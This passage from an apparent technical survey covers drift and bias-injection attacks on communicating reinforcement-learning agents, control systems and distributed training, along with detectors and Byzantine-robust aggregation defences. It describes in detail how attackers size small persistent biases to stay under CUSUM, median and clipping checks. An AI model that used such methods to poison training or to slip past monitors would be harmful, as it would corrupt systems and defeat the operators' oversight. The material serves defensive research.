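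Requiring an attack to change smoothly does not show that its errors build up, because a smooth attack may do all its harm within individual steps. To demonstrate accumulation, researchers would have to compare it with an attack whose biases have the same sizes but keep changing direction.

### TCRL and a cap that loosens

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study agents that must earn rewards while keeping a safety cost low, for example by staying out of a hazardous zone. Their cap on change grows during the episode:

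new cap = old cap + α × size of the last perturbation,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the cap on change starts at 0.02, α is 0.1 and the cap per step is 0.1. An attacker that pushes as hard as it can reaches the cap per step at step 4. By step 21 the cap on change has passed 0.2, which allows even a complete reversal from +0.1 to −0.1. From then on, it no longer restricts the attacker at all.

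The TCRL defence trains a network to estimate the highest safety cost an attacker could cause within its limits, and keeps that estimate below a threshold. It also discourages rewards that are correlated over time or whose distribution changes abruptly, to make the agent's rewards harder for an attacker to predict.

Xu and colleagues tested a simulated ball and a simulated car on two tasks each. The table gives average safety costs, where lower is better. The uncoupled attack is designed to maximise the cost, and the coupled attack to raise the cost and lower the reward.

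| Task | Undefended, uncoupled attack | Undefended, coupled attack | TCRL, coupled attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 76.4 | 75.4 | 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 10.6 | 241.5 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 25.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 282 | 30.8 | 0.2 |

The coupled attack harmed the undefended agent far more on Ball-Run, about as much on Ball-Circle and much less on Car-Circle. It also seems to have done less harm on Car-Run, but the figure of 282 lacks the decimals of the other results and may be a misprint. Coupling didn't consistently make attacks more harmful. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of coupling, because the two attacks have different goals.

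TCRL kept safety costs low in all four tasks, but the attack may not have been close to the worst possible. On Car-Run, the defended agent earned a reward of 760 at no safety cost without an attack, and 900 at a cost of 0.18 under the coupled attack. An attacker that wanted to lower the reward and raise the cost would have done better to leave the observations unchanged. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher reward to TCRL's cautious strategy when it isn't attacked. That may explain why the reward could rise, but it doesn't show that the attack was a strong test.

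The networks were feed-forward, so no error could build up in a hidden state. Xu and colleagues say coupled perturbations do harm through cumulative effects, and give examples such as a light that shines more and more brightly into a car's camera. Their experiments don't measure how much of the harm is cumulative.

### Striking at critical moments

Standen and colleagues provide the best evidence for the rival strategy of attacking at critical moments. At each step, their attacker calculates how strongly each agent's choice of action depends on the messages it receives. The attacker selects the most sensitive agent and the messages that most affect that agent's choice, then attacks only if the sensitivity exceeds a threshold. Depending on the threshold, it attacks on about a quarter, half or three quarters of the steps.

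On the large Traffic Junction map, up to 20 cars shared their observations. Their average reward was −28.2 without an attack and −218.4 when the attacker struck at about half the steps. Each collision subtracts 10 points, and the cars under attack had 18 collisions on average.

A comparison with another timing rule shows how much timing matters. This rule attacks when the ratio between an agent's highest and lowest action values is large. It also attacked about half the steps and changed the victim's action every time, but the reward fell only to −29.4. The cars can only stop or go, so both attacks forced the same kind of mistake. They differed mainly in when they attacked and which car they targeted.

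Attacking more often didn't always do more harm. The attack that had lowered the reward to −218.4 lowered it only to −177.6 when used at about three quarters of the steps. Choosing the messages deliberately didn't help the attacker on this map either, since messages chosen at random at about half the steps lowered the reward to −227.7. On a simple navigation task, some attacks even improved the team's performance, which Standen and colleagues take as a sign that the agents had not learned the task as well as the attack assumed.

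None of this requires errors to accumulate, because 18 collisions can result from 18 separate mistakes. The reward counts every collision, so the damage adds up even if one false message doesn't make the next more effective. The attack can also switch cars whenever another becomes more vulnerable, whereas a drift attack has to keep pushing the same memory in the same direction.

It isn't clear whether these victims were recurrent, because Standen and colleagues write each agent's action values as a function of its current observation and don't mention a recurrent memory. The agents also had no defence such as a median. The results therefore reveal little about drift, but they show that an attacker with a limited number of strikes may have a better option than drift.

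The attacks again had little effect on agents that used RIAL. On the large map, these agents' average reward was −25.8 without an attack and between −24.9 and −30.1 with about half the steps attacked. The sensitivity-based attacks almost never changed an agent's action.

The spacing between valid messages probably explains part of this. A RIAL message here is a pair of numbers, each 1 or −1, so any two valid messages are at least 2 apart. The attacker could move a message by a distance of at most 1, which is no more than halfway to another valid one. Standen and colleagues suggest that receivers could replace each incoming message with the nearest valid one, which would remove small perturbations.

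Rounding messages to discrete values would stop a drift attack made up of tiny numerical shifts, but a compromised sender could still cause slow drift by occasionally sending a wrong but valid message. If the receiver's memory adds messages up, an error of 1 once every ten messages accumulates as fast as an error of 0.1 in every message.

### A decisive experiment

No published work seems to have tested a drift attack on recurrent agents that combine each other's messages with a median or trimmed mean. In distributed training, small biases can get past such rules, but they add up in a model's parameters rather than in an agent's memory. The agents attacked in GRAD had recurrent memory but received no messages, and those in the Traffic Junction attacks did not apply robust aggregation to their messages.

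A direct test needs a task in which agents must remember what their teammates told them, such as following the raft through cloud. The same sender should remain compromised throughout, with its biases kept within the normal spread of honest messages. The episode should last much longer than the receiver's memory, and every result should be compared with a run without the attack.

If the team performs badly, the harm could have built up in the hidden state, built up in the world, or come from a few mistakes at critical moments. Four controls would help separate these explanations.

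| Control | If errors build up in memory | If they build up only in the world | If critical moments do the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sizes, random signs | Most of the harm disappears | Most of the harm disappears | Some of the harm remains |
| Same biases, random order | Little changes | Little changes | The harm drops sharply |
| Memory cleared midway | The memory error drops at once | The agent stays off course | Little changes |
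| Attack stopped early | The memory error fades at the network's own rate | The agent stays off course | New mistakes stop |

Giving the biases random signs tests whether errors accumulate. In the earlier example with a = 0.99, random signs cut the error in memory to about a tenth. Researchers should match the shifts in the aggregated message, not just the biases the attacker sends, because the spread of honest messages may allow a larger shift in one direction than in the other. They should also repeat the test with many random sequences, since a few will contain long runs of the same sign by chance.

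Clearing the memory can distinguish accumulation in memory from accumulation in the world, which random signs can't do. In a simulator, researchers can clear it by replacing the hidden state with that of the honestly informed copy described earlier. Setting the hidden state to zero would also erase useful information and could do harm of its own. If they make the replacement after step 50 of the same attack, the error should drop from 3.9 to zero and then climb back to 3.9 by step 100. They need to measure the error immediately after the replacement because, with a = 0.9, it would be back near its limit long before the end of the episode, and the final result would look as if nothing had changed.

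Stopping the attack early shows how long the damage lasts. If the attacker stops after step 50, the error should fall from 3.9 to 2.4 by step 100.

Applying an attack's biases in random order tests whether their timing matters, but only if the biases vary from step to step, because a constant bias is the same in any order. If the receiver forgets, an old bias counts for less than a recent one, so the order makes some difference even to a pure drift attack.

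Finally, the experiment should compare drift with strikes at critical moments using the same total bias, such as 0.01 at each of 100 steps against 0.1 at ten chosen steps. With perfect memory, both leave the same error at the end, so an attacker who can recognise the critical moments may do more harm with the ten strikes. A drift attacker doesn't have to recognise those moments, and each drift bias is a tenth of the size.

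## Detecting a drift that no single round reveals

In any one round, a drift bias is small enough to be mistaken for noise. Over many rounds, the noise in honest agents' messages mostly cancels out, while a bias that always points the same way accumulates. A receiver that adds up deviations over time can therefore detect an attack that it would miss by checking each round alone.

### A threshold for each round, or a running sum

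Suppose for now that the receiver knows the correct value of each message. The deviation d(t) is the message at step t minus its correct value. Honest deviations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker adds a constant 0.3 to each.

A three-sigma test raises an alarm when a deviation exceeds three standard deviations. The attack increases the chance of an alarm at each step only from 0.13 to 0.35 per cent, so alarms remain rare.

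The standard cumulative test is the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It starts at S = 0 and updates

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + d(t) − k)

at every step, with an alarm when S exceeds a threshold H. The allowance k keeps honest noise from building up. A second copy with the signs reversed watches for drift in the other direction.

With k = 0.15 and H = 10, S loses 0.15 per step on average when there is no attack, and keeps falling back to zero. During an attack it gains 0.15 per step on average and takes about 53 steps on average to reach 10. That is shorter than the 67 or so steps the average gain alone would take, because the floor at zero discards early runs of negative noise.

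The false-alarm rate is how often a test fires when there is no attack, and the detection delay is the number of steps from the start of an attack to the alarm. Any test can react faster if allowed more false alarms, so a fair comparison must use the same false-alarm rate for each test. This CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every 540 steps, and so does a per-round test with its threshold at 2.9. The table gives the approximate average number of steps before each test fires.

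| Constant shift | Per-round test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 540 | 540 |
| 0.1 | 390 | 190 |
| 0.3 | 215 | 53 |
| 1 | 35 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of 0.3 four times as fast but a shift of 3 more slowly, so a receiver has reason to run both tests.

False alarms increase with the number of tests. A receiver with four teammates and messages of 16 numbers needs 128 CUSUMs to watch every number in both directions. If each CUSUM gives one false alarm in 540 steps, the receiver gets one about every four steps. Raising H to about 26 restores the rate of one in 540 steps for the whole set, but the delay in detecting a shift of 0.3 then grows from 53 steps to about 156. That delay is long compared with many episodes in the experiments described so far, which last 200 steps or fewer.

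### What a silent test guarantees

Because of the floor at zero, S(t) is never less than S(t−1) + d(t) − k. Adding this up over T steps gives

S(T) ≥ d(1) + d(2) + … + d(T) − kT.

If the test hasn't fired, S(T) is at most H, and so

d(1) + d(2) + … + d(T) ≤ H + kT.

This bound needs no assumption about the noise or the attacker's strategy. With k = 0.15 and H = 10, the deviations can add up to at most 25 after 100 steps and 160 after 1,000 without raising an alarm. A three-sigma test allows up to 300 and 3,000.

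The same limit applies to every stretch of steps within the episode, so it is useful for memories that forget. If a memory has retention factor a and adds each deviation in full, its error can't exceed H + k / (1 − a) before the test raises an alarm. At a = 0.99 this bound is 25, compared with 300 under the three-sigma test.

**The CUSUM limits the rate of drift but doesn't prevent it.** A compromised sender can keep S at zero forever if it replaces the noise of an honest sender with a constant deviation of exactly 0.15. If it only adds 0.15 to a noisy message, S wanders at random and crosses 10 after about 125 steps on average. Only a test that measures the spread of a sender's messages as well as their sum could detect the missing noise.

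Setting k to zero would remove the permitted drift, but S would then wander in the same way under noise in honest messages, and H would have to be much higher.

### Slower drift leaves less evidence

Suppose the attacker wants deviations that add up to 10 and can take any amount of time. Honest noise over T steps adds up to about √T. Over ten steps, a total of 10 is 3.2 times the typical noise, which stands out. Over 100 steps, it equals the typical noise, and over 1,000 steps, it is only about a third as large. For a constant bias in Gaussian noise, the sum contains all the relevant evidence, so a more sophisticated detector can't avoid this limit.

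The same calculation shows a limit on undetected drift. If the total drift reaches three times √T, a test of the plain sum will probably catch it. For example, a receiver that knows the episode will last 1,000 steps could set its threshold at 95, tighter than the CUSUM's limit of 160. In a memory that adds up its messages, honest noise alone causes errors of around √T, so a drift that escapes the best test is at most a few times larger than the error the team would have had anyway.

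But both results assume that the receiver knows the correct value of each message and how noisy honest messages are. Control engineers often have a model that provides this information.

### Stealth and damage in control systems

In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) attacked a real system of four connected water tanks controlled over a wireless network. A model of the tanks predicted the sensor readings, and an alarm went off if the difference between prediction and reading reached 0.4 in a single step.

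Their bias injection attack adds a constant bias but phases it in:

new bias = β × old bias + (1 − β) × final bias.

With β = 0.95, the first step adds 5 per cent of the final bias, and the bias takes 45 steps to reach 90 per cent of its final value. The attacker altered one pump command and one sensor reading. One tank overflowed after about 155 seconds, with no alarm. The attacker then removed the bias, and the water levels returned to normal.

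To plan this, the attacker needs to know how a constant bias eventually affects the tanks and the residual, but doesn't need live data. Teixeira and colleagues also work out the most damaging constant bias that keeps the residual within a given limit. In their linear model, halving the limit halves the damage.

The detector in the experiment judged each step alone, so the result doesn't show that gradual biases escape cumulative tests. The attackers had sized the bias to leave a steady residual of 0.25. A CUSUM test with an allowance below 0.25 would have added up the excess until it raised an alarm. An attacker who knew about the test could shrink the bias until the residual matched the allowance, but would then do proportionally less damage.

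Some attacks produce no deviations for a detector to add up over time. In another run, the attacker sent both pumps false commands that grew geometrically, in a pattern whose effects on the sensor readings cancel out in theory. One tank was empty after about 25 seconds. The alarm went off only later, after a pump had reached its limit and the pattern broke down.

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, study what an attacker can achieve against any detector, even one that uses the entire history. They call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector can reliably catch it while making the chance of a false alarm shrink faster than about e^(−εk) over k steps. ε is closely tied to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the readings with and without the attack. For a constant shift of 0.3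 in unit noise, this divergence is 0.3² / 2 = 0.045 per step. The chance of a false alarm can then fall to around 1 per cent after 100 steps, so even a faint attack becomes detectable if it lasts long enough.

They then derive a limit on the damage, measured as the average squared error in the predicted sensor readings. With one sensor, and in units of the normal variance of the residual, the attack can add at most u, where

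u − log(1 + u) = 2ε.

At ε = 0.01 the limit is about 0.21, and at ε = 0.0001 it is about 0.02. Making an attack a hundred times harder to detect therefore lowers the limit on damage only about tenfold. At ε = 0 the limit is zero, so an attack that no detector could distinguish from normal operation does no harm by this measure.

The attack that reaches the limit adds fresh random noise at every step instead of drifting, and it works for systems in which the attacker can shape the sensor readings freely. A constant bias at ε = 0.01 adds only 0.02 to the squared error, a tenth as much as the random noise. But squared error is measured separately at each step. In a memory that adds up its inputs, the bias would accumulate while the random noise would mostly cancel.

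The reassuring result for ε = 0 also depends on trustworthy sensors. Bai and colleagues let the attacker change only the control commands, so any damage shows up in readings the defender can trust. They also exclude systems in which effects can cancel, as they did in the emptied tank. A drone in cloud has no trusted reading of the beacon's position, and an error in its estimate may not show up anywhere.

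### Designing a detector for the faintest attack

Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, study how strongly a defender's estimator should correct itself after each residual. For each setting, they find the constant bias that is hardest to detect among those that do a given amount of damage. They then look for the setting that makes this worst-case bias easiest to detect.

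They tested the method on a simulated building with six rooms and five temperature sensors, four of them open to attack. At each step, the attacker closed 1 per cent of the remaining gap between the current bias and its final value. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent per step, detection took an average of 43.7 steps with a standard Kalman filter and 25.0 steps with the setting they designed for long-running biases.

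The attack built up slowly, but two of its target biases were 0.98 and 0.82, while the sensor noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1. By step 25 the larger bias was about twice that standard deviation, which helps explain why a test of single steps did so well. Dong and Teixeira also tried a detector that examines a window of past residuals. It became reliable later in the attack but took longer to react than the single-step test, much as the CUSUM does when the shift is large.

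The design for long-running biases does not cover agents whose memory adds up its inputs perfectly, because it assumes that no part of the system has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. In such systems, a bias can stop affecting the residual while its harm continues, so a detector has to catch it near the start. Detection also depends on an accurate model. When the true system differed from the model by up to 20 per cent, false alarms under the new setting rose from 0.5 to 8 per cent.

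All three control studies use linear models with known noise. Communicating agents could add up residuals in the same way, but they usually lack a model that predicts what an honest teammate would send.

### What to compare a message with

The receiver could compare each sender with the others. In the drone example, drones 2 to 5 report 9, 11, 13 and 13 metres, and the median is 12. Their deviations from the median are −3, −1, 1 and 1. With an allowance of 2 metres and a threshold of 10, a CUSUM flags drone 2, which is honest, after 11 steps. Drone 5, the compromised one, never triggers an alarm and has the same deviation as the honest drone 4.

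The receiver could learn each sender's usual offset before deployment and subtract it. This would help with a miscalibrated sensor, but not with differences in what the teammates see, which change during an episode.

Comparing an agent with its teammates cannot detect a drift that the whole team shares. While the raft team drifted 10 metres in 20 rounds, drone 5's report was the median every time, so a CUSUM on its deviation from the median would have stayed at zero.

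The receiver's own observations are a better reference, since the attacker controls only messages. Drone 1 can compare a report with its own sighting of the beacon, but only when it has one. If it sees the beacon every tenth step, a shift of 0.3 takes about 530 steps to detect instead of 53. In cloud it can't run the test at all. With learned messages, the receiver would also need a way to infer from its observation what an honest teammate would have sent.

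The remaining option is a prediction from the receiver's hidden state. It is available at every step, even in cloud, and can draw on everything the receiver has learned so far, but that includes what the receiver learned from past false messages.

### When the reference drifts too

Suppose drone 1 compares the median report with its own estimate before moving the estimate a tenth of the way towards it. The false median is one metre too far east. The deviation shrinks from 1 metre to 0.9 and then 0.81, because the estimate is moving towards the false value. With an allowance of 0.3 metres, the CUSUM peaks at 3.6 after 12 steps and is back at zero by step 33. By then the estimate is almost a metre off and the deviations are too small to raise the CUSUM again, so the receiver has to catch this attack early.

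An attacker with more freedom can keep the error growing. Each deviation moves the estimate by a tenth of the deviation's size, so the error in the estimate is a tenth of the summed deviations. As long as a CUSUM with k = 0.15 and H = 10 raises no alarm, the error after T steps is at most a tenth of 10 + 0.15T in units of the noise, or 16 after 1,000 steps. The attacker can get close to this limit by keeping the median 0.15 ahead of the estimate as the estimate moves. This strategy, which is behind the integrated-bias theorem for vehicles, fails if enough honest teammates know the right answer.

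A drifted reference can also make the receiver reject honest reports. Suppose drone 1 ignores any report more than 2.5 metres from its own estimate. At first the estimate is 11, all four reports pass, and the median of 12 moves the estimate east. After seven steps the estimate is above 11.5, so drone 1 starts to reject drone 2's honest report of 9. The median of the remaining reports, 11, 13 and 13, is 13. The estimate then moves toward 13, so a check meant to exclude false reports doubles the final error from one metre to two.

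### Two learned filters

R-MACRL, the defence that Xue and colleagues built against their own message attack, filters messages between senders and receivers. A detector network estimates the probability that each message is malicious. If it flags a message, a second network replaces it with a reconstruction of what the sender would have sent. Xue and colleagues trained both networks on messages they had labelled as altered or genuine.

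The filter restored most of the lost performance against the attacker it had trained with. With TarMAC on the easy Traffic Junction map, the success rate rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. When Xue and colleagues froze the filter and let the attacker train again, the team's return with CommNet fell by about 30 per cent in one version of the hunting task and 20 per cent in the other. R-MACRL therefore trains a set of attackers and a set of filters against one another, as GRAD does. In the same two versions of the task, this raised the expected return from 40.7 to 41.8 and from 31.9 to 35.4.

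Xue and colleagues define the detector as looking only at the content of the current message, without any record of the sender, so it must give two identical messages the same score. When drone 5 reports 13 metres, just as honest drone 4 does, the filter has to accept both messages or flag both. More training can't change this. The retrained attacker shows that the filter has gaps, but the experiment doesn't establish whether the new attack was a slow drift or a series of separate tricks.

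ADMAC's reliability estimator draws on the receiver's memory. Yu and colleagues give the example of a teammate reporting a target at a spot that the agent has already searched and found empty. This check can catch a lie that looks plausible on its own, but a ten-centimetre shift in the reported position wouldn't contradict anything the agent remembers.

The training labels also let small biases through. Yu and colleagues label a message as reliable if it favours the action the agent would most probably have chosen without an attack. If the beacon is far to the east, a report that is ten centimetres off still favours flying east, so the estimator learns to accept it. These labels are sensible for ADMAC, which doesn't store messages, but would be dangerous in an agent that does.

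ADMAC largely avoids the problem of a drifted reference because false messages can change its hidden state only through the agent's actions. Yu and colleagues trained the estimator on runs in which the agents never carried out the actions that false messages prompted, so its training data included no states caused by an attack. The estimator still performed well in later tests that included such states, but none of the attacks in those tests pushed steadily in one direction.

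Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator works poorly when a message carries information that the receiver can't check, as is the case for drone 1 in cloud. A designer might respond by storing messages in the hidden state, which would give the estimator more to compare new messages with. But old false messages could then make it rate drone 5 as more reliable than drone 2. TarMAC may already have this weakness, since its attention weights depend on a hidden state that stores messages. This is an inference from how the two systems work, and neither Xue and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues test it.

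## Aggregating across time with sender histories

A sender history is a record of what each teammate has sent over past rounds. A receiver could use one to look for a sender whose errors always point the same way, but neither R-MACRL nor ADMAC keeps one. The best theory and experiments on sender histories come from distributed training, where small biases have defeated medians and trimmed means in practice.

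### Small biases in distributed training

The corrections that a server combines in distributed training are usually gradients. A gradient is the direction in which the network's loss (its error on the task) rises fastest. In each round, every worker computes a gradient from a small random batch of data, and the server moves the network's weights a small step in the direction opposite to the combined gradient. Honest workers' gradients differ because their batches differ, so an attacker can disguise a harmful gradient as normal variation.

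The weights act as the memory. Take one weight, w, whose best value is 0, and let the loss be μw²/2. The curvature μ measures how sharply the loss bends around its minimum. The gradient is then μw. If attackers shift the combined gradient by b in every round and the server takes steps of size η,

new w = w − η(μw − b) = (1 − ημ) × w + ηb.

This is the same recursion as for the hidden state, with a retention factor of 1 − ημ. The weight settles at b/μ, whatever the step size. For b = 0.1, it settles at 1 if the curvature μ is 0.1 and at 10 if μ is 0.01, because old errors fade slowly when the loss is nearly flat.

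Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, based an attack on this principle. In their setting, workers send back updated weights instead of gradients. The compromised workers use their own data to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each weight across all workers, then all report the same value, a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean. They choose the largest shift that still leaves enough honest workers further out to make their value the median. With 24 of 50 workers compromised, only two honest workers need to be further out, and Baruch and colleagues give the largest such shift as 1.75 standard deviations.

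The study tested a smaller shift of one standard deviation on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with about 20 per cent of 51 workers compromised. Accuracy was 59.6 per cent without an attack. In relative terms, the attack reduced it by 45 per cent with a trimmed mean and by 66 per cent with Krum, a rule that picks the one submission closest to its neighbours. Plain averaging did best, with a 28 per cent reduction, because the honest majority diluted the small shift. All the defences in the study treated each round separately.

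These results alone don't prove that the harm came from accumulation. In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) added the missing control by repeating the attack against a trimmed mean with the sign of the bias reversed in every round. Training converged normally. In the original attack, the biases in consecutive rounds were almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 (1 means the same direction). This alignment required no planning, because each bias is a multiple of the honest spread, which changes slowly during training.

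### Why the server needs to know who sent what

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a large class of rules can't escape this problem. They call a rule permutation-invariant if its result stays the same when someone shuffles the senders' names separately in each round. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all qualify. For any such rule, and enough workers, there is a training problem on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by an amount of order

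δσ² / μ,

where δ is the compromised fraction of workers and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise. The one-weight example has the same form. If the attackers can cause a squared shift b² of about δσ² in each round, the weight settles at b/μ, and the extra loss there is μ(b/μ)²/2, or about δσ²/(2μ).

As in the single-round proof, two problems look alike, this time to a server that ignores names. The example has 100 workers, at most 24 of them compromised, and a noise variance of at most 1. In the honest problem, every worker has a 4 per cent chance each round of drawing an unusual batch, whose gradient is 5 lower than the others. These batches contain real information, and they move the best weight from 0 to 0.2/μ. In the attacked problem, the best weight is 0 and honest workers never draw an unusual batch, but the compromised workers imitate the pattern by sending about four such gradients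 per round. The server ends up with the same weights in both problems, so they must be wrong for at least one.

Knowing which worker sent each gradient reveals the attack. Over 100 rounds of the honest problem, each worker sends about four unusual gradients. In the attacked problem, 76 workers send none, and the other 24 send about 17 each if they split the unusual gradients equally.

For a fixed curvature, the theorem gives a lower limit on the error, not unlimited growth, although Karimireddy and colleagues describe such attacks as leading to divergence. The limit grows without bound only as the curvature approaches zero, just as error in a hidden state does as the retention factor approaches 1.

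**Memory defeats this attack only if it records who sent each message.** A recurrent receiver that combines messages with a median has plenty of memory, but shuffling its teammates' names would leave its hidden state unchanged. The theorem is about training, so it doesn't strictly cover this receiver, but the argument about names still applies.

The argument also requires the same workers to stay compromised. If the attacker could choose new ones in every round, it could reproduce the honest problem exactly, including the workers' names, and no rule could tell the attacked case from the honest one. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance. In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that memoryless rules have the advantage of needing only a limit on the number of compromised workers in each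 round. But they suggest that giving up this advantage may be necessary, because small biases succeed against those rules.

### Worker momentum

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is for each worker to send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × current gradient.

The server uses a robust rule to combine these averages, then updates the weights with the result. With β = 0.99, each average covers roughly the last 100 gradients.

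Suppose an honest worker's gradient noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a compromised worker adds a constant bias of 0.1. In one round, the bias is a fifth of a standard deviation. A plain average over 100 rounds divides the noise's standard deviation by √100, to 0.05, but leaves the bias at 0.1, which is now two standard deviations.

Two standard deviations would not be enough to accuse anyone, since about one in 24 honest workers would be that far out by chance. A compromised worker can also ignore the averaging and send whatever it likes. Averaging still helps because it makes the honest workers' messages only a tenth as spread out, so a compromised minority can shift the median only about a tenth as far.

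Karimireddy and colleagues prove that with worker momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared gradient over T rounds falls roughly in proportion to

√( (σ² / T) × (1/n + δ) ),

where n is the number of workers. It approaches zero as training continues, although adding workers doesn't remove the part due to δ. This requires longer averages and smaller steps for longer training runs. The proof ties 1 − β to the step size so that the weights don't move far while an average is forming. Otherwise the older gradients in the average would describe a network that no longer exists.

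They also propose a new robust rule, centred clipping, which uses the previous round's result as a reference point. The server takes the difference between each worker's message and that point, shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to length τ, and moves the reference point by the average of these capped differences. With 25 workers, five of them compromised, and τ = 1, the attackers can contribute at most 0.2 to each round's move.

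Their main experiment trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. It compared five robust rules, with and without momentum, under four attacks. In the two crude attacks, compromised workers falsified either their gradients or the labels of their training images. The other two attacks were time-coupled. One was the attack by Baruch and colleagues. In the other, each compromised worker sent a scaled-down gradient with its sign reversed. Eleven workers were compromised in the reversed-gradient attack and five in each of the others.

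Without momentum, the attack by Baruch and colleagues significantly reduced accuracy with every rule, including centred clipping, whose reference point carries information from past messages but does not record who sent them. Momentum generally improved all the rules, and with it centred clipping performed almost as well under both time-coupled attacks as it did without an attack. This held with well over 10 per cent of workers compromised, the most that the guarantee for centred clipping allows. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) still uses worker momentum, combined with a geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all messages), and by default assumes that five of 25 workers are compromised.

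### Excluding suspects

In the method of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, the server keeps a running total of the gradients each worker sends within a window of rounds. It then finds a worker whose total is close to those of more than half the workers, and excludes any worker whose total is too far from that one. The server uses two windows of different lengths at the same time.

This works like CUSUM, except that the server compares workers with one another instead of with a known correct value. If each round has noise of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1, the summed bias equals the typical summed noise after 25 rounds and is four times the noise after 400. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the server never excludes an honest worker, and that the total error from attackers who stay within the limits grows roughly as √T instead of T over T rounds.

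They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them compromised. Accuracy with only honest workers was 91.7 per cent. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent.

| Attack | Windowed exclusion | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small constant bias (0.3 standard deviations) | 91.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| Gradients from 1,000 rounds ago | 91.4 | 29.4 | 74.4 |
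| Reversed gradients at 0.6 of normal size | 89.3 | 21.4 | 23.1 |
| Reversed gradients at 0.7 of normal size | 92.1 | 21.6 | 20.0 |

Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed the two reversed-gradient attacks to do as much harm as possible to their own method. When the reversed gradients were scaled to 0.6 of normal size, the server detected none of the attackers, but accuracy fell by only about two points. At 0.7, the server detected some of them and accuracy did not fall. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the 0.6 attack lowered accuracy by about eight points. The server also detected none of the workers that sent old gradients, but these did almost no damage.

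In another test, a compromised worker behaved honestly for the first half of a pass through the data and then began adding small biases. Its total then grew in a straight line, and the server soon detected it. The method also worked when the server readmitted every worker at regular intervals and started new records. These resets let workers rejoin after a temporary fault and help the system cope with workers that swap identities between intervals.

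Karimireddy and colleagues object that permanent exclusion is risky and that readmission makes the result sensitive to the length of the window. The exclusion thresholds are also hard to set in practice, since Allen-Zhu and colleagues had to run the task on an honest worker beforehand to choose them. The objection that the proof assumes strictly bounded noise, which rules out even Gaussian noise, is weaker because Allen-Zhu and colleagues state that their results still hold, up to logarithmic factors, if very large values are rare enough.

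### Attacking the remembered reference point

Özfatura and colleagues found a weakness in centred clipping. The server sends out the new weights in every round, so an attacker who knows the step size can work out that round's aggregation result, which the method uses as the reference point for the next round.

Earlier attackers added their bias to the current honest average. Suppose this average is 3 units from the reference point and the attacker adds a bias of 1 at right angles to that gap. The message is 3.16 from the reference point. Clipping with τ = 1 shrinks this difference to a length of 1, so only 0.32 of the bias survives. If the attacker instead adds its bias to the reference point, the message is exactly 1 away and passes unchanged. The bias then becomes part of the next reference point.

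Clipping depends only on a message's distance from the reference point, not its direction. In one setting, the compromised messages had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 with the reference point, compared with 0.3 for honest ones, so the attackers looked more normal than the honest workers. Momentum also helps this attack because it makes the reference point change slowly, so biases at right angles to it line up from round to round.

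With five of 25 workers compromised and β = 0.99, the attack cut accuracy under centred clipping by nearly 35 per cent on CIFAR-10 and by 40 per cent on CIFAR-100. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing pictures, it cut accuracy by 5 to 7 per cent. Özfatura and colleagues assume the attackers know all the honest workers' data and gradients. A compromised teammate usually knows much less, although it may be able to infer part of a receiver's belief from the receiver's messages and movements.

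Özfatura and colleagues propose a defence that makes the reference point harder to predict. The server sorts workers by how similar their messages are to the reference point and draws small, partly random groups from across that order. It clips each group's average in turn, moving the reference point after each one. With β = 0.9, this brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to the unattacked level. The defence weakens if several attackers land in the same group. A stricter version, with two rounds of clipping, removed the effect of the new attack entirely but did no better than ordinary centred clipping against the other attacks.

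Later work has kept the remembered reference point but doesn't settle how safe it is. *Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (2024) notes that the trusted centre may differ from the true mean, and cites a warning that attackers can manipulate a clipping radius that adapts to the data. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that adding a shared memory of the previous result to the workers' updates improved robust rules in most tests, by over 25 per cent in one case with the geometric median. But this kind of shared memory still doesn't identify individual senders, and tests against attackers with other targets give little evidence about attackers who target the memory.

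### From gradients to messages

All honest gradients in these proofs estimate the same quantity, so averaging removes each worker's noise and brings their values closer together. But teammates often differ for lasting reasons. In the drone example, drones 2, 3 and 4 report 9, 11 and 13 metres in every round, so their averages after 100 rounds are still 9, 11 and 13. Drone 5 can still avoid standing out because drone 4 reports 13, and the median is still 12, so worker momentum gives no protection here.

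Excluding senders could make matters worse, because honest drone 2 would again be the first suspect. If the receiver excluded drones 2 and 3, the compromised drone would be one of two remaining senders, and a median could no longer limit its influence.

Distributed training has the same difficulty when workers hold different kinds of data. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) describes how the workers' averages then drift apart, which weakens or breaks robust aggregation. Özfatura and colleagues found that centred clipping with long averages and a small radius failed to train properly on unevenly distributed data even when every worker was honest.

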